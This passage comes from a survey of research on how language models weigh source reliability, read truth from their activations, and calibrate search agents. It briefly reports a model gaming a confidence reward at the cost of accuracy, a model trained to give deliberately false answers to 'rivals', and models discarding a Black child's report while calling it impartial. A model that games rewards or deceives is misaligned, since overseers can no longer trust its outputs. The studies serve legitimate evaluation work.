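For a report of 75%, this gives a best estimate of 74% with the better source and 64% with the worse one. If only 4 of the 16 tosses then land heads, the probability that the better source was right falls from 95% to about 1%, and the best estimate falls to 28%. A good reader therefore discounts a weak source from the start and drops any source that the evidence contradicts.

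The table shows how the two sources affected three of the larger models' estimates of the number of heads expected in the next 100 tosses. The first two numeric columns give the slope of the estimate on the source's figure. The slope is 1 if a model repeats the figure and 0 if its estimate does not depend on it. The benchmark slopes are 0.95 and 0.55. The last two columns give the share of the source's influence that remained after 16 tosses.

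| Model | Slope, 95% source | Slope, 55% source | Influence left, 95% source | Influence left, 55% source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.88 | 0.74 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |

All three relied too heavily on the weak source. Gemma repeated its figure in full, as if the stated accuracy did not matter. By the standard of Li and colleagues, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the weaker source and dropped it when the tosses contradicted it, but it lowered its slope by 0.17, compared with 0.40 for the benchmark. Of three smaller models, Gemma-3-12B only discounted the source, Qwen3-8B only dropped it, and Llama-3.1-8B did neither.

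### Equal estimates with different evidence behind them

A source's figure may rest on a few observations or on thousands. Someone who began with no preference among the possible rates of heads should estimate 50% both for a coin that landed heads once in two tosses and for one that landed heads 20 times in 40. One more head should raise the first estimate to 60% but the second only to 51%. Li and colleagues distinguish the content of a belief, which is the current estimate, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that estimate is worth.

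To measure weight, they compare how much the old evidence and the new evidence each influence the final estimate. If m new tosses arrive,

weight = m × (influence of the old evidence) / (influence of the new evidence).

An ideal reader who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more gives the old evidence four times the influence of the new, so the old evidence has a weight of 16 × 4 = 64. That weight should be the same whether the prompt lists the tosses one by one or gives only the totals.

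For language models, the format made a large difference. Nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when the prompt listed them, and of 9 to 151 when it gave only totals. Larger models came no closer to 64. The wording of the question also mattered. Qwen3-32B treated a source's figure as worth 77 tosses when asked how many heads to expect in the next 100, but only 5.5 when asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads, although both answers should imply the same probability.

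Writing out the arithmetic mostly solved the problem. When three of the open models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old totals, added the new tosses and answered from the sum. They then gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were listed or given as totals. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both formats a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. Coin tosses are an easy case because a model can count them. A travel guide rarely gives any count to reason from, so when a model repeats the guide's date, we cannot tell from the answer alone how firmly it holds that date.

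### Reliable outlets and popular ones

Real web pages seldom come with an accuracy figure, so a model has to use what it has learned about the publisher. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this with 132 real news outlets, chosen so that reliability and popularity varied separately. Each outlet's reliability score combined several published ratings. The researchers first asked a model a question with a numerical answer. They then told it that one of the outlets had given a certain number, which was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, and asked for its answer again. The experiment covered 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials.

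The outlet's reliability had almost no effect. Its correlation with the size of the change was 0.03, compared with 0.07 for popularity. These correlations may be low partly because they mix questions whose answers are on very different scales. A second measure avoids this by comparing outlets on the same question with the same degree of error. The more reliable outlet produced the larger change in 51% or 52% of these comparisons, where chance is 50%.

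Two separate failures contributed. In one version, the models had to rate each outlet's reliability before answering again. Their ratings were only partly accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores. The changes in their answers only partly followed those ratings, with a correlation of 0.46. Because the two failures compound, the correlation between the changes and the published scores was only 0.09, though this was still better than without the instruction.

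Larger and newer models were better at judging the claims. They changed their answers more when given a number that was closer to the truth, and they more often kept answers that were already right. But they were no better at using the source. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that general reasoning helps a model judge a claim, while judging an outlet takes specific knowledge that training may not supply. The newest model they tested was GPT-5.

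The user only claimed that an outlet had published the number, which a model might reasonably have doubted. But two of the models behaved much the same when the prompt said that a web search had confirmed the outlet's statement. Responding to sources is also not enough. Telling models to weigh evidence as Bayes' rule requires made them more sensitive to reliability, but also made them change their answers too much and abandon correct ones more often.

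### Institutions, individuals and repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, seem at first to contradict this, because they found that models clearly prefer some sources to others. They gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, place or product. The tables disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth, and the prompt attributed each table to an invented source. The models therefore had no prior knowledge of the answer or the sources.

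They measured preference as the change in an answer's probability when the sources were added. Suppose a model is choosing between two dates. If it gives one date a probability of 0.50 without sources, and 0.62 when that date is attributed to a government agency and the other to a social media user, its preference for the agency is 0.12. Government sources ranked first overall, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All of them also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

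The two studies tested different abilities. Schuster and colleagues had models choose between two equally plausible claims based only on their sources, whose names revealed what kind of source each was. Ashkinaze and colleagues set a single outlet against the model's own answer, so the model had to know which outlets were reliable. A model can rank a government agency above a stranger and still be unable to rank two newspapers. The sources in Schuster and colleagues' study were also fictional and had no true accuracy, so the experiment cannot show that the models' ranking of them is calibrated, though it may be sensible.

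Schuster and colleagues found that simply repeating the less credible source's information could reverse these preferences. Such a reversal would be reasonable only if each repetition came from an independent witness, as in Laplace's calculation. Fine-tuning reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources.

### A source's record and description

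A prompt can also supply evidence about a source directly. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a 20-week log of two villagers' river forecasts, each of which predicted one of two outcomes. One villager had been right 18 times out of 20 and the other 10 times, which is no better than guessing. For a new forecast, every model gave more credence to the better forecaster's prediction. The gap ranged from 15.5 percentage points (Llama-3.3-70B) to 41.1 (Qwen3.5-27B). If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule with no prior opinion of either villager gives a gap of about 36 points, so Qwen came close and Llama gave the record far too little weight.

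The villagers then gave their opinions about other local events. For example, they attributed a fever that returned every summer to either goat pens or the spirits of a burial ground. Five of the six models gave extra weight to the better forecaster's natural explanations but almost no extra weight to his spiritual ones. They also trusted his natural explanations less if he said that a river spirit helped him forecast.

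Some limit on this transfer is reasonable, because skill with rivers is little evidence of skill with fevers and perhaps even less of skill with spirits. The models also initially gave the spiritual explanations only 0 to 7 points out of 100, and even good evidence moves an estimate that low by only a few points. To address this, Guan told the models to answer as residents of a village where spirits exist. The gap remained in four of the five models. None of the explanations has a true answer, so although these results show where models stop relying on a record, they can't be used to judge whether that is the right place to stop.

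A description of the source can also make a model ignore the source's evidence altogether. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a reporter drew a chip from one of two urns and announced its colour, and the model had to say which urn it came from. The reporter was truthful 80% of the time, but the models had to guess this figure. For example, if one urn is 80% red and the other 80% blue, a red report from an 80% reliable reporter should raise the probability of the mostly red urn from 50% to 68%. A report from a 50% reliable reporter is worthless and should leave the probability at 50%.

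Models treated the report as worthless in 13% of sessions when the prompt did not describe the reporter, 17% when it described him as a white elementary-school boy, and 77% when it described him as a Black elementary-school boy. They often justified the dismissal as impartiality. When they did assess the report, they trusted Black reporters slightly more than white ones, so an audit of only those sessions would miss the main bias.

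Warning the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled the share of reports they discarded. Feedback worked better than the warning when Arnold and colleagues repeated the task for twelve rounds, scoring the models' trust and revealing after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the difference in trust between Black and white reporters with identical records was below 0.02 in four of five configurations.

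### How wording affects persuasion

The wording of a claim can also change how persuasive it is. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, put 3,462 false facts into 19 kinds of wording and tested 18 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They counted a model as persuaded only if it both affirmed the false fact and denied the true one, for example by answering that London is the capital of France and that Paris is not.

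Some of the differences were sensible because the wording gave information about the evidence. Models believed claims more when the prompt cited an authority, and less when it said that the capital of France "might" be London or that "my brother believes" it is. But orders such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were also among the most persuasive wordings, as were a formal tone and the tone people use with small children. None of these makes a claim more likely to be true. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were harder to persuade overall.

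The effect of a source can also depend on the wording of the claim. Guan asked models to rate the credibility of meaningless New Age statements, attributed either to a physicist or to a spiritual leader. People in an earlier study had rated the physicist as more credible, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. The models rated the spiritual leader as more credible in 10 of 12 tests and showed no clear preference in the other two. When the same sentences used words like "entropy" and "decoherence", the models rated the physicist as more credible in 10 of the 12 tests. Their ratings seem to have depended on whether the speaker suited the vocabulary, since both versions were meaningless.

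In medicine, a formal tone can make a false claim look like part of a patient's record. A 2026 study by Omar and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* ran 3.4 million prompts on 20 models, using real hospital discharge notes, health myths from social media and 300 scenarios approved by clinicians. According to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, existing safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from invented ones in familiar clinical language. To separate the effect of the setting from that of the claim, a study would need to put the same false claim in both a discharge note and a social media post. A model would have good reason to trust the note more, because hospital records are usually more accurate than posts, but that trust would also make an error in the note harder to catch.

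## Whether models keep truth and context apart internally

When a model reads the travel guide and answers 1859, its reply doesn't show whether 1869, the year it learned in training, still has any effect inside the network. Researchers look for such effects in the model's activations, which include the hidden states that probes take as input. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, each of the 32 layers produces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for every token.

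A truth probe is trained on statements instead of answers. Researchers give the model statements already marked true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", record the hidden state at the last token, and fit the probe's weights to separate the two groups. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write the probe as

P(statement is true) = σ(w · h),

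where w is the list of weights and h is the hidden state minus the average hidden state. If a hidden state had only two numbers, the weights (1.5, −1) would turn the state (2, 1) into 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 2, and σ(2) is 0.88. The state (0, 1) would give −1, and σ(−1) is 0.27. The weights can be pictured as an arrow from the false statements towards the true ones, which researchers call a truth direction.

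A probe can separate true statements from false ones by detecting something other than truth. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences about cities was almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind. But when Poulis and colleagues tested it on negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUROC was close to 0, meaning it ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. It may have learned which cities and countries belong together. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence. The direction separating true statements from false ones also changed when the prompt asked the model to judge whether the statement was correct.

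A truth direction could track what is true in the world, what is true given the text so far, or a mixture of the two. With the travel guide in the context, a probe that tracks truth in the world would still give 1869 a higher probability than 1859, while a probe that tracks truth given the text would do the reverse.

### How premises move a truth probe

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this by putting premises before the statement the probe judged. They used small models from two families, Llama 2 and OLMo. In one dataset, the statement was a proposed answer to a school science question, and the premises were facts that supported or contradicted it. In the other, the premise was a caption for a picture the model could not see. The prompt marked each premise as "correct" or "incorrect". In other versions, they replaced the premises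 with unrelated ones or with random letters.

They measured how far the original premise moved the probe's probability and called this the premise effect. One score recorded movements in the wrong direction. Four others measured consistency, each as a multiple of the premise effect:

- **E1:** how far random letters moved the probability.
- **E2:** how far an unrelated premise moved it.
- **E3:** how far a premise marked "incorrect" still moved it in the original direction.
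- **E4:** how much the probability differed between the premise marked "correct" and the same premise marked "incorrect".

Suppose a supporting premise raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.80, but only to 0.60 if the prompt marks it "incorrect". The premise effect is 0.30, so E3 is 0.10/0.30 = 0.33 and E4 is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67. E3 would be zero for a model that accepted every "correct" and "incorrect" mark, and E4 would be zero for one that ignored the marks and used its own view of the premise, but the two scores can't both be zero.

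On the science questions, the probes mostly followed the text. For example, a Llama-2-7B probe trained only on statements without premises gave supported answers an average probability of 0.78 when the premises were marked "correct" and 0.59 when they were marked "incorrect". For contradicted answers, the averages were 0.24 and 0.41. Its E3 was 0.21 and its E4 was 1.36. The researchers found no layer in which a probe was both better than chance and unaffected by the premises, so they could not isolate a judgment based on memory alone.

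However, the probes did not follow the text consistently. When a supporting picture caption was marked "incorrect", the probability rose from 0.67 to 0.71. The model had no independent information about the unseen picture, so its hidden states probably did not reflect the word "incorrect".

Irrelevant premises had large effects. For the same science probe, E1 was 1.04 and E2 was 0.90, so random letters changed the probability about as much as a real premise did. Training the probe on statements with premises roughly halved E1 and reduced E2 to 0.58. Neither score measures the direction of the change, so we can tell that the probe's readings were unstable but not whether irrelevant text made statements look truer.

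In a final experiment, Schouten and colleagues shifted the hidden states of affirmed premises against the truth direction in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, to represent them as less true. The probability of answers the premises supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of answers they contradicted rose. The model therefore seems to use this direction when it draws conclusions from its context. This is some of the best evidence that truth directions influence a model's conclusions rather than only reflect them, though it comes from one 2023 model.

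*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared truth directions with and without a document in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The truth direction for a statement was the difference between the hidden states for a true and a false completion. The study measured the angle between the directions found with and without the document, where 0° means the direction is unchanged and 90° means the two are unrelated. The angle was near 90° in early layers, fell sharply in the middle layers and never reached zero. Documents written to contradict a model's memory changed the direction more than documents that agreed with it.

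This shows that contradiction changes the hidden states, but it does not show which kind of truth the direction tracks. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both differences without changing the angle between them. Adarsh and colleagues also found no consistent link between the angle and the probabilities the model gave its answers.

### False facts supplied in a prompt

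A more direct test is to put a false claim in the context and check which answer the probe marks as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with Llama 3.3 70B. Their false claims ranged from plausible news to an altered law of gravity. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, though the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, another model wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one.

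The probe was trained on ordinary true and false statements and then applied to pairs of answers, one matching the real fact and one matching the prompt. For most claims, it marked the prompt's answer as true and the real fact as false, but for the most absurd claims it often did not. A confidence number from such a probe would therefore reflect the document's errors. With the travel guide in the context, it would probably be high for 1859.

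The model had retained the real facts, though. It gave the false answer much less often when a further instruction warned that it had learned something false and told it to answer according to what it actually believed. Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting does not change what the model believes. If so, the standard probe was measuring something that a prompt can change more easily than belief.

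### Conversations that reverse the reading

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes similar reversals without a document that states the false answer. The main tests used Gemma 3 27B. The researchers replayed a finished conversation to the model as if it had taken part, then added a yes/no question with each possible answer in turn and recorded the hidden state at "yes" or "no". A probe trained on general questions scored both answers. The result is a margin:

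margin = sum over questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer).

A negative margin means that, overall, the probe puts false answers above true ones.

The first attempt showed that a probe can easily track a model's behaviour instead of the truth. When the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers, the probe's margin became negative. They therefore retrained the probe with opposite-day examples, labelled according to the real facts, so that it ranked the answers correctly whether or not the model was answering in reverse.

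Even this sturdier probe failed in two replayed conversations. One was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model endorsed the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. In both, the margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's answers changed in the same way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on general questions and from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras. On questions about its own identity, such as whether it is a language model, accuracy fell from 90% to 63%.

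The chakra result is clearer than the one on machine consciousness, where people disagree about the right answers to some questions. A probe can pass a test on general facts and still be wrong about the subject under discussion.

Lampinen and colleagues ran several checks to find out whether the model's beliefs had changed or it was only playing a part:

- **A live conversation:** having Gemma write its own side of the consciousness conversation gave similar results to replaying someone else's script.
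- **A debate:** when two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with each speaker.
- **Fiction:** two science-fiction stories that the user had asked for, one about a society living inside the sun and one about a language model that becomes conscious, had much less effect.
- **A correction:** after one more exchange, in which the model criticised its earlier replies about chakras, the margin moved part of the way back but stayed negative.

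The debate is the strongest evidence for role-play, since a belief would not normally reverse with every message. The small effect of fiction also supports role-play, because the model was telling a story there, not speaking for itself. Under either explanation, the probe's reading is wrong relative to the world. But if the model is only playing a role, it may still contain knowledge that contradicts the role, which a better probe could find.

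A 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a weaker version of the same reversal, and a 4-billion-parameter one barely changed, so this problem may not disappear as models grow. The evidence covers only a few conversations, and the researchers did not establish what causes the change inside the network.

### Signals of reliance on the context

Other researchers have tested whether a model's activations show where its answer came from. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) gave four models a false statement, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", followed by a sentence to complete about the same subject. They labelled each completion by whether it matched the statement or the model's memory, then trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. On kinds of fact it had not been trained on, the classifier's accuracy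 was as high as 87% (for Pythia-1.4B), compared with 50% for guessing. At the first token, accuracy was no better than chance, as expected, because that token comes before the false part of the statement.

This label records the source of an answer, so it differs from both the context label and the world label. It doesn't establish whether the answer is true, since a remembered answer can be false. Still, a user who has reason to distrust the travel guide would benefit from knowing that 1859 came from it.

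In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) looked for signals of both correctness and reliance in six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They asked trivia questions without documents and trained classifiers to predict from the first output token's hidden state whether the answer would be correct. The classifiers were right 68% to 79% of the time, or about 75% on average, compared with 57% to 74% for always guessing the more common outcome. The gain was largest for Qwen2.5-7B, at 78% against 57%. These classifiers used the world label, but the researchers did not test them with a misleading document in the context.

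For the second question, they gave each model a correct document and a version in which another model had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. They measured reliance on the context as

reliance = context score − λ × memory score.

The context score is the similarity between the hidden states of the answer and those of the context tokens the model attended to most. The memory score measures how much the feedforward layers, which are thought to store much of a model's factual knowledge, change its predictions. The factor λ puts the two scores on the same scale.

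Averaged over four models, reliance was higher with the correct document than with the altered one for 79.2% of questions. The models' stated confidence was higher with the correct document for only about 20%. The second figure counts ties as failures, so it doesn't show that the models were usually more confident with the altered document. They may often have stated the same confidence for both.

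A system in use could not apply this test directly, because the test compares two versions of a document for the same question, while a user usually has only one and doesn't know whether it is correct. Altered documents can also contain clumsy replacements, which may make them easier to detect than real errors. The result does show that a model's activations can carry information about a document's quality that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

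Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, found a signal of reliance in an unexpected place. At its last step, a model multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Some directions in the hidden state have almost no effect on these scores. The researchers took the 5% with the least effect, which they call the dark space, and measured how much of the hidden state lies in it:

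Dark Matter Ratio = length of the part in the dark space / length of the whole hidden state.

To test what this part does, they shuffled it among the tokens of a prompt in layers 20 to 23. For comparison, they also shuffled another part of the hidden state, chosen so that shuffling it harmed general text prediction by the same amount. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B preferred the expected answer, which is the document's false answer in the first two rows and the true answer in the others, where there was no document.

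| Test | No change | Dark part shuffled | Comparison part shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| False document, NQ-Swap | 88% | 22% | 81% |
| False document, ConflictQA | 98% | 54% | 99% |
| Memory, cities | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| Memory, sports | 95% | 93% | 81% |
| Memory, celebrities | 96% | 95% | 80% |

Shuffling the dark part badly damaged the model's ability to use documents but left recall almost intact. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the NQ-Swap score fell from 83% to 65%. This suggests that the two abilities depend on partly different components, as separate signals would require. But damaging the dark part did not restore the remembered answer. On NQ-Swap, the probability of that answer rose by almost the same amount as the probability of an unrelated wrong answer.

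Kuleshova and colleagues then combined the ratio with the kind of memory score Liu and colleagues used, to detect replies that the supplied text does not support. Across six models and three tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.77. The detector usually matched or beat other methods, though often by a small margin. Its best result was 0.77, for Mistral-7B on long answers, where the probability of the model's own answer scored 0.75. The researchers state that their detector measures faithfulness to the text, not factual accuracy. It would therefore not flag a reply that correctly copied 1859 from the guide.

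### Training a probe to separate the two

Training a probe only on accurate documents has the same drawback as testing a model only on them. The two labels agree on almost every answer, so the data can't determine which one the probe learns. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Jayabahu calls this problem "perfect aliasing" when the labels always agree, and demonstrates it with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model should report that number if the user claims to be an ally, and the other number if the user claims to be a rival.

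Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it gave the false answer to rivals in every test. A probe trained only on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true number in conversations with rivals. With allies, the true number and the expected answer are always the same, so the probe could have learned either, and its low score doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same hidden states. It was also trained on about twice as many examples, so the mixture may not explain the whole gain.

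The same arithmetic applies to false documents. Suppose that every document in a test is wrong and that each question has two candidate answers, the true one and the document's. Every answer then has opposite context and world labels, so

AUROC for truth = 1 − AUROC for support.

A probe that identifies the document's answer with an AUROC of 0.95 has an AUROC of 0.05 for truth. A very low AUROC for truth can therefore mean that the probe detects what the document supports very well.

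The game doesn't show that a probe can read truth about the world in this way, because the prompt states the secret number and the probe may have read a stored copy of it. In the travel guide example, the true year isn't in the context and would have to come from the model's memory. Training a probe on one kind of disagreement also doesn't guarantee that it will work on another. Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day examples in training, but their probe still failed after the conversation about chakras.

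Slocum and colleagues ran the closest test of whether models keep truth and context apart when a prompt contains false claims. After their standard probe failed, they gave a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, 20 false and 20 true facts, and added 20 that it had not been given. They trained a new probe on 59 of these subjects, with false claims marked as false, and tested it on the one left out. The probe identified most of the false claims, including those supplied by prompts. The main exceptions were plausible claims that the researchers had trained into the model's weights.

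The model's hidden states did distinguish most false claims in the prompt from real facts, even though an ordinary truth probe confused them. It should then be possible to read two confidences from one model, one for whether the guide gives 1859 and another for whether the canal opened that year. But the second probe may have relied on something other than truth. The researchers examined one such probe and found that it drew partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios and to ordinary-sounding text. A false date in a dull travel guide might not activate either kind of feature. They also tested only whether the probe classified each claim correctly, not whether its probabilities were calibrated.

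Even an ideal probe could recover only what the model has learned or can infer from its context. If a model never learned that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, its activations contain no memory of that date. If its context includes a guide that gives the date as 1859, its confidence that 1859 is true would have to depend on its estimate of the guide's reliability, and models often estimate reliability poorly.

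## Search agents and long conversations

A search agent is a language model that finds its own documents. It receives a question, writes a search query, reads the results, and decides whether to search again, open a page or answer. Everything it reads and writes stays in its context, so its earlier conclusions become part of the evidence for its later ones.

Suppose an agent looking for the year the Suez Canal opened finds the travel guide and notes the wrong year, "1859". If it then searches for "Suez Canal opened 1859", the results will favour pages that contain that date, including pages that copied the guide and histories that give 1859 as the year digging began. Several pages now seem to agree on 1859, but the agent found them by searching for that date. A search program also returns results for a false claim as readily as for a true one, so the agent gets no signal that it has gone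 wrong.

### Calibration errors of browsing models

The best-known test of such agents is OpenAI's BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) takes 830 of these questions and replaces the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so that the search program can be changed while everything else stays the same. The weaker search program matches keywords, and the stronger one matches meanings. The agents state a confidence with each answer, and the calibration error, which is similar to ECE, compares these confidences with the world label.

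| Model | Accuracy, weaker search | Calibration error, weaker search | Accuracy, stronger search | Calibration error, stronger search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 69% | 35% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 52% | 29% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16% | 22% | 36% | 13% |
| o3 | 49% | 13% | 63% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 14% | 70% | 9% |

Better search usually reduced calibration error, though not for o3. Models with low accuracy were not always poorly calibrated. Claude Opus 4 was about as accurate as GPT-4.1, but its calibration error was less than a third as large.

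Newer models can still be badly overconfident on hard questions. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 questions about Korean media, places, schools and other subjects, with a limit of ten searches per question. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model at 46%, with an ECE of 0.32. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was only 30% accurate but had a lower ECE of 0.18. The questions and search limit differ from those in BrowseComp-Plus, so GPT-5.5's higher ECE doesn't show that it is worse calibrated than GPT-5.

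One common failure, which Lee and colleagues call "candidate capture", resembles the Suez example. An agent settles on a plausible candidate before checking all the conditions in the question, then searches only for support. One agent, asked about a song from a particular television drama, started from the clues about the song, settled on the wrong drama and returned a song from that drama's soundtrack. The answer had some support in the pages the agent had read, but it didn't fit the question.

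Wrong answers also tended to follow more searches. GPT-5.5 averaged 9.2 searches when it was wrong and 7.1 when it was right, presumably because harder questions take more searching. A calibrated agent would therefore become less confident as it kept searching, unless it found decisive evidence.

Stated confidence is still useful for ranking answers. According to *BrowseConf* (2025), the better of two models was right only 53% of the time when it stated 90% to 94% confidence. But its accuracy was close to zero when its confidence was below 70%, and more than twice the overall average when its confidence was above 95%.

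### Copied words and token probabilities

Kook, So and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, studied search agents that attempt each question eight times and choose an answer by a vote in which confident attempts count for more. They found that words copied from retrieved documents get inflated token probabilities, an effect they call "copy inflation". Once a page is in the context, the next word of a copied phrase is easy to predict whether or not the phrase answers the question, so its probability mostly measures the model's confidence in the copying.

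In Tongyi-DeepResearch, the agent Kook and colleagues examined most closely, the log-probability of copied tokens was 0.50 higher on average than that of other tokens, which makes a copied token about 1.6 times as probable. Half of all attempts copied at least 93% of their content words. On questions where all eight attempts failed, the average confidence score was still 87% of its highest level. When the researchers removed the documents from the context, the log-probabilities of copied tokens fell about twice as much as those of other tokens, so the documents caused at least part of the difference. But leaving copied words out of the score did not make it better at identifying correct attempts, so copying is not the only problem.

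Their alternative ignores the model's probabilities and compares the answer with the documents:

weight of an attempt = largest share of the answer's words found in any one retrieved document.

On BrowseComp-Plus, this weight separated Tongyi-DeepResearch's correct attempts from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the confidence score, and voting accuracy rose from 66% to 71%. The weight is a crude measure of support by the context, so an agent that copied "1859" from the travel guide would get the highest weight whether or not the date was right. It predicts truth well here because the benchmark's documents are mostly ordinary web pages, and wrong attempts tend to match them less closely.

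### Search tools and code tools

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked whether tools in general make models overconfident or only some do. They compared web search, an "evidence tool", on factual questions with running code, a "verification tool", on mathematical ones. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with no tool, with a prompt that offered the tool, and after reinforcement learning that trained it to use the tool by rewarding good results.

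The table shows the model's average confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three settings.

| Questions | Tool | Confidence, no tool | Confidence, tool offered | Confidence, trained with tool | Accuracy, no tool → trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 16% → 43% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 19% → 27% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 12% → 18% |
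| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 16% → 20% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 63% → 77% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident. Within each row the questions are the same, so their difficulty can't explain the change. But the design doesn't isolate the type of tool, because every search question was factual, every code question was a maths problem, and the two trained versions were trained by different methods. The model was also 97% confident in its wrong maths answers before it had any tool, which left almost no room for an increase. A cleaner test would give the same model both tools on questions that either could help answer.

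Training with search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, but accuracy changed too, so overall calibration did not necessarily get worse. If these confidence figures are typical of all the model's answers, the gap between confidence and accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 0.72 (0.88 − 0.16) without search to 0.52 (0.95 − 0.43) after training with it. On HotpotQA the gap hardly changed, from 0.67 to 0.69. The approximation seems reasonable, since Xuan and colleagues report similar ECEs for the trained search agents, 0.53 and 0.70. Search therefore made the remaining errors harder to spot, but it probably improved overall calibration on Natural Questions.

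They attribute this to the different feedback the tools give. Faulty code often crashes or produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. They suggest that the model treats searching itself as due diligence and treats words shared between the query and a page as evidence. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by varying how often searches came back empty.

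### Rewarding calibrated confidence

To reduce the overconfidence, Xuan and colleagues added stated confidence to the training reward. An existing method gives 1 point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracts the answer's Brier score. With this reward, a correct answer given with zero confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, and a wrong answer given with zero confidence also earns 0. A model can therefore avoid any penalty by giving wrong answers and saying it has no confidence in them. The new reward separates the two cases. For a stated confidence q, it is

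correct answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −β₂ × q²,

where β₁ and β₂ are positive weights. A correct answer now earns at least 1, and a wrong one earns at most 0.

The table gives results for the same small model. SimpleQA Verified is a set of factual questions that it did not see in training.

| Training reward | Natural Questions: accuracy | Natural Questions: ECE | SimpleQA Verified: accuracy | SimpleQA Verified: ECE |
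|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43% | 0.53 | 35% | 0.61 |
| Existing confidence reward | 22% | 0.09 | 21% | 0.03 |
| New confidence reward | 46% | 0.30 | 37% | 0.19 |

The existing reward gave by far the best calibration but roughly halved accuracy on Natural Questions. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the model exploiting the reward. The new reward maintained accuracy and still cut the ECE substantially. It also helped with code, lowering ECE from 0.69 to 0.57 on AIME 2024 and from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500.

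The reward uses reference answers, so it trains calibration relative to the world. But the search agents read only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia during training, where most pages are accurate. The improvement carried over to live web search, but neither test included pages written to mislead. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently.

### Confidence partway through a search

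An agent could also report its confidence at every step, which would let a user stop a failing search early. It isn't obvious what such a number should mean, because several different next steps may be reasonable. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines it as the probability that the whole task will eventually succeed, given everything so far:

confidence at step t = P(final answer is correct | history up to step t).

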